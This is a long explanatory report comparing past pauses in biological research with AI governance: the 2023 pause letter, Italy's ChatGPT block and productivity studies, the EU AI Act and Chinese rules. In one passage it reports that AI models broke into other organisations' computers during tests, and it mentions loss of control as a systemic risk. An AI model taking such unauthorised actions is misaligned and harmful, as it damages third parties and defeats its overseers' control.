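In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered a strain of bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Work that gives an organism new abilities is called gain-of-function research, and the worry is that a more dangerous germ could escape or that someone could copy the method. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing his results.

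In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, and asked everyone else to pause voluntarily. The two main exceptions were tests on natural viruses that scientists didn't expect to make the viruses more dangerous, and projects that an agency exempted as urgent for public health or national security. The pause stopped about 20 projects, and the NIH later let roughly half of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began to review such proposals individually.

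The government has since tightened the rules, though slowly. A broader oversight policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to end federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to revise or replace that policy within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). In May and June, the NIH told researchers how it would carry out the order (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). But in September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a new policy and that the NIH still seemed to be funding risky virology.

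The United States Government (2026) issued the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bars federal money for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful, more contagious or resistant to treatment. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. If an experiment only might lead to one of these outcomes, an independent panel must review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists, like developers who test an AI model for dangerous abilities, may discover what they have made only after making it. If they find that their work may fall under the ban, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Scientists who violate the policy, or their institutions,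 can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to set up the review panel and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review bodies. The May 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies' guidance and the review system are in place. Neither the policy nor the suspension makes privately funded gain-of-function research illegal, and the United States Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all gain-of-function research would take further legislation.

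Nobody has tracked pathogen research as closely as stem-cell research, so it is hard to know whether these pauses moved it to other countries or into private laboratories. The new policy may produce some data, because it requires institutions that take federal life-science money to report similar work they do with other funding.

### Why some halts held

The 1974 pause held partly because few laboratories could do the experiments and their heads mostly knew one another. Stem-cell research was small too, with only 42 papers on human embryonic cells in the first five years. In a field that small, it's difficult to publish forbidden work without colleagues noticing. Academic scientists are rewarded mostly for publishing, so journals and peers have power over them, but they can still fail to stop someone who works in secret. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of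 twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite wide agreement among scientists that nobody should do this yet. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

It also helped that scientists had asked for the 1974 pause themselves and expected it to end at a meeting. Bush imposed his limit on a field that mostly disagreed with him and gave no date for lifting it. Furman and colleagues interpret the recovery as a sign that scientists look for ways around restrictions they reject, and those at rich universities had more ways to do so. Controlling funds worked well on NIH grant holders in 1977 but rather badly on Harvard in 2004, because it works best on people who have no other source of money.

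Substitutes made scientists less tempted to break the rules or leave. Weakened bacteria let them do much of the work they had feared to do in 1974, and Genentech used synthesized genes to make insulin. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells back into something close to embryonic stem cells, and a year later it did the same with human cells. For many purposes, researchers then no longer needed embryos. Japan was among the countries that Vakili and colleagues class as restrictive, and its rules may have encouraged the discovery, though one case isn't enough to prove that.

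### Where the comparison with AI fails

Withholding grants would do little to halt frontier AI research, because companies pay for most of it themselves. A government that wanted to stop the research would have to ban it by law, as the Sanders–Casar bill would. In biology, the United States has been reluctant to pass such bans, even for experiments it considers too dangerous under any circumstances.

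Companies also have more to lose with AI. In the early 2000s, treatments from embryonic stem cells were so far off that fewer than 3% of the American researchers worked for businesses. Insulin, by contrast, already had a large market. The contest to clone it produced Genentech and helped produce Biogen, which Gilbert co-founded, and it gave scientists a strong reason to find a way through or around the rules. AI is commercially more like insulin than stem cells, and governments also fear that a rival country will get ahead. Companies have no obvious way to earn the same revenue without more capable models.

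Stem-cell lines are physical material that laboratories have to keep alive or frozen, and they tend to deteriorate with age. The German authorities could tie an import permit to a particular line and check when it was made. A trained AI model is a file, and a copy works as well as the original. Working across borders is also easier in AI. An American biologist who wanted to use forbidden lines needed a separate laboratory or a partner abroad. An AI researcher can run experiments on a foreign data centre from home, unless export controls or the data centre's owner prevent it.

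Even bans on biological research have stopped short of software. Under the July 2026 policy, scientists may use computer models to design new germs, provided that no country, institution or person of concern is involved. The prohibition applies once they plan to make the germ in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials will monitor AI use in hazardous biology, but the policy doesn't ban it outright.

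AI should be easier to control in one way. Gilbert could take his laboratory equipment on a plane, but nobody could do that with the chips needed to train a frontier model, at least while training takes so many of them.

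## The 2023 pause letter and Italy's order against ChatGPT

The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA began with a letter from scientists, and in March 2023 some AI researchers tried the same approach. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The letter had no legal force. On 30 March Italy's data-protection authority issued a binding order against ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and people in Italy lost access to it for four weeks. The press called the order a ban, but it did not require anyone in Italy to stop research.

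### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for a pause of at least six months that outsiders could verify and that included "all key actors". It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories couldn't arrange a pause quickly.

The signatories wanted a pause mainly because companies were racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could understand, predict or reliably control. They also worried about propaganda, lost jobs and machines that might eventually replace people, and they didn't think unelected technology executives should decide such things. OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and that the leading developers might have to limit how fast they increased their training compute. The signatories said that time had come.

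During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In 2023 nobody knew how to show that a large model met that standard. The signatories also wanted governments to create AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and make developers liable for harm.

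*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the Future of Life Institute did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. It suggests defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by training compute. But OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 took, so another company could only guess whether its next model would exceed the limit.

The letter has 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks who advised on the text, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Elon Musk also signed, and in July he announced his own AI company.

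The signatories named human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, gain-of-function research and eugenics as precedents, and the institute added the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. But the pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research mostly affected academics, whereas the institute was asking competing companies to postpone their next product.

### Objections to a pause

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, called the proposed moratorium a terrible idea because better models would help people in areas such as education and health care. He also thought it would be bad policy for governments to halt a technology they didn't understand. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, accepted rules for products but opposed slowing research. Ng and LeCun had a point about the harm of delay, but many of the applications Ng had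 in mind could have gone ahead with GPT-4, which the signatories wanted to leave in use. A six-month pause would have delayed any further improvements by six months.

Other critics thought the letter distracted from harm that companies were already doing. Its first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They responded with a statement criticising the letter for dwelling on imaginary powerful minds. They wanted regulators to deal with worker exploitation, data taken without consent and the concentration of power in a few companies. The Future of Life Institute replied that it also cared about present harms and had supported laws against them. But a pause on larger models would have done little about these complaints, since they concerned systems already in use.

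Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too little. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, which states would enforce with military strikes on data centres if necessary. Some sympathisers worried about a partial pause. *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said a pause would probably have been harmful if only some laboratories had stopped.

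The institute told people who feared foreign competition that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It also admitted that the reforms it wanted would take longer. A longer pause would have given governments time to pass those reforms, but made the worry about rivals harder to dismiss.

### What governments did instead

The leading laboratories did not agree to a pause, and no government imposed one. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, so OpenAI may have met part of the request for its own reasons. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next large model.

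Governments preferred testing and voluntary cooperation. On 1 and 2 November 2023 Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together to understand the risks, but accepted no limits on training. Several companies voluntarily agreed to let governments test new models before release. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an order that required reports on the largest training runs but let them continue.

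The signatories therefore got some of the oversight they wanted, but not the pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. It has more than 134,000 signatures.

### Italy's order of 30 March 2023

The Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, opened its inquiry after press reports of a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March, as its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) states. The resulting data breach involved users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to the news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later the authority's president used an urgent procedure to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The full board ratified his decision on 8 April.

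The president relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. He objected that OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected. More importantly, he found no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the company's algorithms, La Voce di New York reported in *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia raccoglie illecitamente dati personali* (2023).

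IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, notes that the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and that OpenAI then blocked Italian users itself. OpenAI had little choice, because it could hardly run a chatbot without processing what users typed.

Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, criticised the order on legal grounds. He thought the authority had acted in haste, given poor reasons and missed the fundamental questions about AI and privacy law. The authority did become more precise after it held a video meeting with OpenAI's managers on 5 April. Six days later, in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), it set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April before the authority would suspend the order:

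- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT;
- let people in Italy object to that use;
- let them correct false information about themselves, or have their data erased if correction was technically impossible;
- show users a privacy notice before they registered;
- stop treating its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on their consent or on its own "legitimate interest";
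- give users an easy way to object if it chose legitimate interest;
- ask users their age and turn away those who said they were minors.

For the two remaining conditions, OpenAI had until 15 May to run an information campaign in the Italian media and until 31 May to submit a plan for real age checks. It restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April.

The authority came close to regulating research when it challenged the use of personal data for training. Ordering OpenAI to train a new model without that data would have interfered with development. But the authority's conditions let OpenAI keep its existing models and train new ones, provided that it gave a different legal basis for using the data and let people object. Italian universities and companies remained free to build and study AI models throughout.

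The dispute over training data continued for almost three years. In November 2024 the authority decided to fine OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company had not adequately shown a legal basis for training on personal data. The Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Reuters' *Un tribunal italien annule l'amende de 15 millions d'euros*. Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy* says the court did not rule on most of the accusations. It decided that the case had belonged to the Irish authority since February 2024, when that authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its base in the EU. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. The judgment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI had a legal basis for the training.

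### What happened to Italian programmers

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the block to measure how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. They followed over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those in Italy with those in Austria and France before and after the block. Furman and colleagues applied the same method, difference-in-differences, to stem cells.

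The result that attracted attention was a fall of about 50% in Italian output over the first two working days. "Output" here meant releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. Only about 2.4% of the programmers published one on a given day. The fall appeared only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. The Italian sample included about 960 of them, so about 23 would publish a release on a normal day, and a 50% fall means roughly a dozen fewer. With so few releases, the margin of error for the fall runs from about 10% to 90%. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and releases recovered within days.

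Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the programmers had lost time looking for ways around the block. On the first working day, the Google search index for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user seem to be in another country, was 52 points higher in Italy than they would have expected. Use of Tor bridges, which are harder-to-detect entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9% over the week. But the search data cover everyone in Italy, so they can't show how many of the programmers regained access to ChatGPT.

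A year later the same economists replaced this paper with a larger one that reached a different conclusion. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at the four working days on either side of the block. The only significant overall effect they found was that Italians closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT's code in early 2023 was often wrong, so beginners may have wasted time on errors they couldn't spot. ChatGPT may also have distracted them.

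Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Beyond Code*. They compared users in Italy with users in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all, over 16 weeks, counting new projects, code changes and requests to merge those changes. Italian output was 6.4% lower during the four-week block. The newest quarter of users produced 15.2% less, while the output of more experienced users did not change significantly.

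| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | over 8,000 | over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time under the block | first days | four working days | four weeks |
| Overall effect | releases down about 50% for two days, only for users with an organisation | none, except fewer closed issues | output down 6.4% |
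| Less experienced users | mixed | output up | output down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the shorter period in the rival study. This can't be the whole explanation, because they found an even larger fall of 8.7% in the first week alone. The choice of comparison countries or how each team measured output and experience may matter more. Bonabi and colleagues' weekly results are also uneven, with visible falls in the first and fourth weeks and little change in between.

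Some Italian programmers could have kept using ChatGPT through VPNs, which would hide part of the effect. If a quarter of them had kept full access and been unaffected, an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of 8.5% for the rest. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, although Bonabi and colleagues found little sign that they switched to it.

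A modest, temporary loss seems more plausible than a collapse, but it is uncertain whether beginners lost or gained. The studies also measure ordinary programming in public projects, so they can't show whether a ban on AI research would work. Four weeks was too short for companies to move abroad, and they had no legal reason to do so.

### Blocks on other AI services

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, has also acted against other chatbots. In February 2023 it acted against Replika, an American companion app, and on 30 January 2025 it ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Apple and Google had already stopped offering its app in their Italian stores. The Garante doesn't always order companies to stop processing data. In July 2026 it fined the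 company behind Character.AI, another American chatbot, €158,000 for privacy violations, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported.

Other governments restricted DeepSeek in narrower ways. In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator got the company to suspend new downloads for about two months, though existing users could keep using the app. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices, and Taiwan told public agencies not to use it. These measures were about data and security. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, Musk's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent.

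None of these measures stopped researchers from training or studying a model. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so an Italian laboratory could still download them and run or modify them on its own computers, although ordinary users could no longer install the app.

Sometimes a company itself keeps its service out of a country. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the places where ChatGPT was unavailable, and write that China, Russia and North Korea had banned it. But OpenAI also chose which countries to serve, and in 2024 it cut off developers in China who had been reaching its models anyway. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, continued to train powerful models of their own.

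Headlines about a country banning AI usually refer to a block on one foreign service, which governments can impose quickly under existing laws. Italy's authority acted within ten days of the ChatGPT bug, and it could act against a single company without deciding which AI research was dangerous. A research ban would normally require a new law, and the public would notice it less, since most people use chatbots but few train them.

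## The European Union and China: rules on release, exemptions for research

Italy's privacy authority stopped ChatGPT under a law that was not written for chatbots, but the European Union and China now have rules specifically for AI. Both sets of rules are strict about what companies offer to the public, and people who want lighter regulation often cite them as the strictest in the world. But a laboratory that only wants to train or study a model rarely needs a regulator's permission, even if the model is very large. The main complications are that the European Union requires some models to be reported during training and that China has a system of ethics review.

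### What the EU forbids

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its parts have taken effect in stages. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited eight practices, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm;
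- exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause such harm;
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life;
- predicting whether a person will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits;
- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build facial recognition databases;
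- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to deduce someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation;
- identifying people from a distance in public, in real time, for law enforcement, except for a few purposes such as finding abducted people or preventing a terrorist attack.

In 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

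The Commission justifies the original bans by saying that the practices inherently violate fundamental rights, including dignity, equality and privacy. None of the ten bans in Article 5 depends on how capable a model is, so a company could train the most powerful model in the world without violating them. A fairly simple program could break the rules if a town hall used it to score residents.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to selling a system, supplying it for use or using it. The ban on identifying people in real time applies only to use, so a company may still build and sell the equipment. The ban on scraping faces comes closest to restricting development, because a developer might want a database of scraped faces to train a recognition system, but the developer may still use images from a lawful source. Fines for violating Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide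 turnover, whichever is higher.

### The research exemptions

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. A university that builds a model purely for experiments is exempt under Article 2(6) for as long as it uses the model that way, while a company developing a product is exempt under Article 2(8) only until it releases the product or puts it to use.

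Recital 25, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, justifies the research exemptions on the grounds of freedom of science. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects scientific research from constraint. The limits of the EU's powers probably mattered too, because most of the Act rests on its authority to set common rules for the single market. That authority is a good basis for regulating products but an awkward one for banning an experiment that nobody plans to sell.

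Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, researchers may study how people react to subliminal or deceptive stimuli from an AI system, although a company that sold a harmful product using the same techniques would break the law. A developer may also try out manipulative features before release.

The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing on the public. A town that wants to try live facial recognition in the streets during carnival must follow the rules on facial recognition or use one of the Act's special procedures for supervised tests, even if the people it plans to identify are volunteers. A commercial AI system doesn't become exempt just because scientists use it in their work. Other laws continue to apply, including the privacy law that the Italian authority used against OpenAI.

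The words "sole purpose" will probably cause the most arguments. A company that trains a model for experiments and then uses it to write software for customers has a second purpose. But a company might call its work research for as long as possible, and outsiders would find that claim hard to check.

### Duties that begin during training

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that publishing a model's weights under an open licence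 does not exempt a developer from these additional duties.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples of systemic risk, such as making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, losing control of an autonomous model, and spreading disinformation on a large scale. The EU responded to these risks with duties to test and report, even though they are much closer to the concerns of people who want to ban superintelligence than anything Article 5 prohibits.

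The law presumes that models above the 10^25 threshold pose systemic risk. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the Commission can also classify smaller models this way, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. This lets it address models that become dangerous through better training methods or because very many people use them.

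A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Recital 112 of the EU AI Act explains that developers plan large training runs and reserve the computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends. Take the model with 405 billion parameters described earlier, which needs about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Suppose its developer has 16,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

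16,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second

10^25 ÷ (6.4 × 10^18) ≈ 1.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 18 days

The whole run takes about 69 days. If the developer had not foreseen crossing the threshold, it would have to notify the Commission by day 32, with more than half of the training still to do. A developer that planned the run properly would know much earlier that it would cross the threshold, perhaps before training began.

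The developer must notify the Commission but does not need a licence from it. The developer can argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, and can continue training while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the developer only takes on more duties. The Act sets no upper limit on training compute.

It is unclear how this duty fits with the exemption for work before release. The most natural reading is that the duty applies to companies that intend to put the model on the European market. A company with no such intention could argue that it has nothing to report.

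### Models that stay inside a company

OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) examines whether the law covers the period before a model's release and considers the question open. He works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

His main argument for coverage is that the Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system into service "for own use in the Union". The Commission reads this phrase similarly, giving the example of a public authority that builds a system to predict benefit fraud and uses it without ever selling it. By analogy, a developer that gives its own staff in Paris a new coding assistant would have put that system into service.

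This argument has some gaps. It covers AI systems, meaning complete tools that people can use, but the special duties for general-purpose models depend on a model being put on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the legal definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before market release. Most staff at the leading American developers work outside the EU, so their use of a model may not count as use "in the Union". Under Recital 97, a company's own model doesn't count as being on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

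Suppose a company uses its latest model to design the next one. If the next model will be a product, the company could hardly claim that this process isn't essential to its products. But it could describe the work as research and claim the exemption in Article 2(6). Pistillo reads that exemption as covering only models developed and used solely for scientific research, so the company would lose it if its legal department also used the model. His reading fits the phrase "sole purpose", but no court has confirmed it, and a company could avoid the restriction by keeping a separate copy of the model for its researchers.

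### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But developers do not have to wait for its approval.

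The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the Commission. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which may be when the Commission made the requests public. One set of requests covered safety, including outside evaluations and protection against theft. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks about it.

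These requests followed the summer's incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The Commission contacted both companies, among others, as cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported. By October the Commission was reviewing the replies, and Arab48 reported that Chinese companies had received requests too. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) explains that a request comes before any formal investigation. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

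On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies "to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes him as saying that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. As far as public reporting shows, it had done none of these by early December.

A recall is the Commission's toughest power over a model, but it only affects access to the European market. The developer could still keep the weights, study them and train a successor. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, also seems to treat danger as a reason to restrict release rather than development. She told reporters that a company shouldn't put a system on the market if it considers that system very dangerous, but she did not say that the company shouldn't have built it.

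The EU has postponed its requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants, because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. According to Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI*, most of these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Commission wanted the date to depend on when the standards became available, but the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates. The delay helps companies that sell high-risk products but makes little difference to researchers, whose exemptions the EU did not change.

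### Does European law restrain research anyway?

The best evidence that the Act covers development before release comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts to help developers comply with the Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Pistillo points out that they promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue developing the model only if they find the risks acceptable. A signatory that discovered an unacceptable risk halfway through training would have to reduce it or stop, so for that company the promise would then work like a ban on further development.

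The Act can also affect research funding. Companies pay for frontier research with the revenue they expect from products, so higher selling costs leave less money for research. A developer that wants to sell in Europe must consider documentation, copyright and privacy when it collects training data, long before it has a product. Some companies have released products later in Europe than elsewhere, though a late release doesn't show that they did less research.

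The promise in the Code is weaker than it sounds, because each company defines which risks it will accept. The Code is voluntary, although a developer that refuses to sign must still show that it meets the law's requirements. Nobody has reported a case of the Code making a company abandon a training run. Outsiders might not hear about such a case, so the lack of reports isn't strong evidence either way.

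Copyright law also gives European researchers more freedom to collect training data than it gives businesses. Under a 2019 directive, universities and other research organisations may copy works to which they have lawful access in order to analyse them for scientific research, and publishers can't opt out. Commercial developers may copy such works only if the owner has not reserved the rights. For universities, paying for computers is likely to be a bigger obstacle than copyright.

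The Act probably places some limits on companies that train very large models for the European market, and few on academic research. Its effect on cases in between is uncertain, especially for companies that use unreleased models for their own work.

### China's plan to lead in AI

China's leaders decided to promote AI before they wrote most of their rules for it. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. The goals were for China to match the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council also wanted the core AI industry to reach more than 1 trillion yuan a year by 2030.

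The same plan called for laws, ethical standards and ways of assessing AI safety. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting basic AI research while improving ethical rules and risk monitoring. A general ban on training advanced models would contradict this policy, which the government has followed for almost a decade.

### The 2023 rules on generative AI

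China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The draft referred to research and development as well as services. It would have required companies to ensure that everything their models generated was true and accurate, which nobody knew how to do. If a model produced forbidden content, its developer would have had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence.

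The final measures, in force since 15 August 2023, are milder. Companies must take effective steps to make the content more accurate, but the three-month deadline is gone. The government also added an explicit exclusion for companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI but do not offer it to the public in China, a point on which European law is less clear.

Companies must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithm for any public service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category officials apply broadly. The process is called filing, but it works much like a licence for release, because in practice a company waits for the regulator to accept the filing before it launches a chatbot. By the end of 2024, the national regulator had accepted 302 generative AI services.

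A technical standard from 2024 gives a good idea of what the assessment involves. Testers ask a model at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. They then check whether it refuses the right questions. Out of 300 that it should refuse, it must refuse at least 95%:

0.95 × 300 = 285

Out of 300 that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5%:

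0.05 × 300 = 15

The second test includes questions about China's political system and culture, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. The assessment requires a lot of work on the finished model. It does not test whether the model could escape human control, and it sets no limit on training compute.

### Ethics review before research starts

China does have one system that applies directly to research. Under measures in force since December 2023, universities, research institutes and companies that do ethically sensitive work in AI must set up an ethics committee. The committee must approve each such project before it starts, and can demand changes or reject the proposal.

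Seven kinds of research need a second review by outside experts. Several are biological, such as altering the genes of human embryos in basic research. Three of the seven concern AI or could easily involve it:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations with safety or health risks.

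China's national government requires an ethics review of research on algorithms that steer public opinion, which is closer to licensing research than anything in the EU's AI Act. A European team could rely on the Act's research exemption to build and study such an algorithm, though its university might require its own ethics review. If Chinese officials interpreted the category broadly, it could include every large language model.

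The system is less restrictive in practice than this suggests. Each institution appoints the committee that makes the first decision, and a company's committee may be reluctant to stop its employer's main project. Research can also skip the expert review if another official approval process already checks its ethics. There is no public data on how many AI projects the committees have rejected. Chinese developers have continued to release new models every few months, so the reviews can't be causing long delays for most of them.

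### Rules on human-like services

China's newest major AI rules cover companion chatbots. Five government bodies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. People's Daily Online's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) calls the rules' approach "development with security", which means encouraging innovation while supervising riskier services more closely.

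The main worry is that people will become emotionally dependent on software. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI. Companies must now remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, intervene when someone seems to be in crisis, and avoid designing services to be addictive.

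China's rules on virtual companions cover services that simulate a human personality and offer continuous emotional interaction. They do not cover scientific research services without such interaction, customer service or work assistants, according to Hunton's *China’s First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect*. A company must submit a safety assessment when it launches a companion service and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These thresholds are based on audience size, whereas European law uses the size of the training run to identify models that need extra attention.

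The political aims are just as explicit. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) lists content that companion services may not produce, beginning with anything that harms national security or encourages people to overthrow the socialist system. The same rules promote Chinese work on algorithms and chips, so officials evidently see no conflict between strictly controlling chatbot output and supporting the underlying technology.

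Xinhua reported that the companies behind Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's largest AI services, responded before the deadline by announcing that they would suspend the services' AI agent features. This was a considerable loss for people who used the features, but the companies kept their models and could continue to improve them.

### Statements about human control

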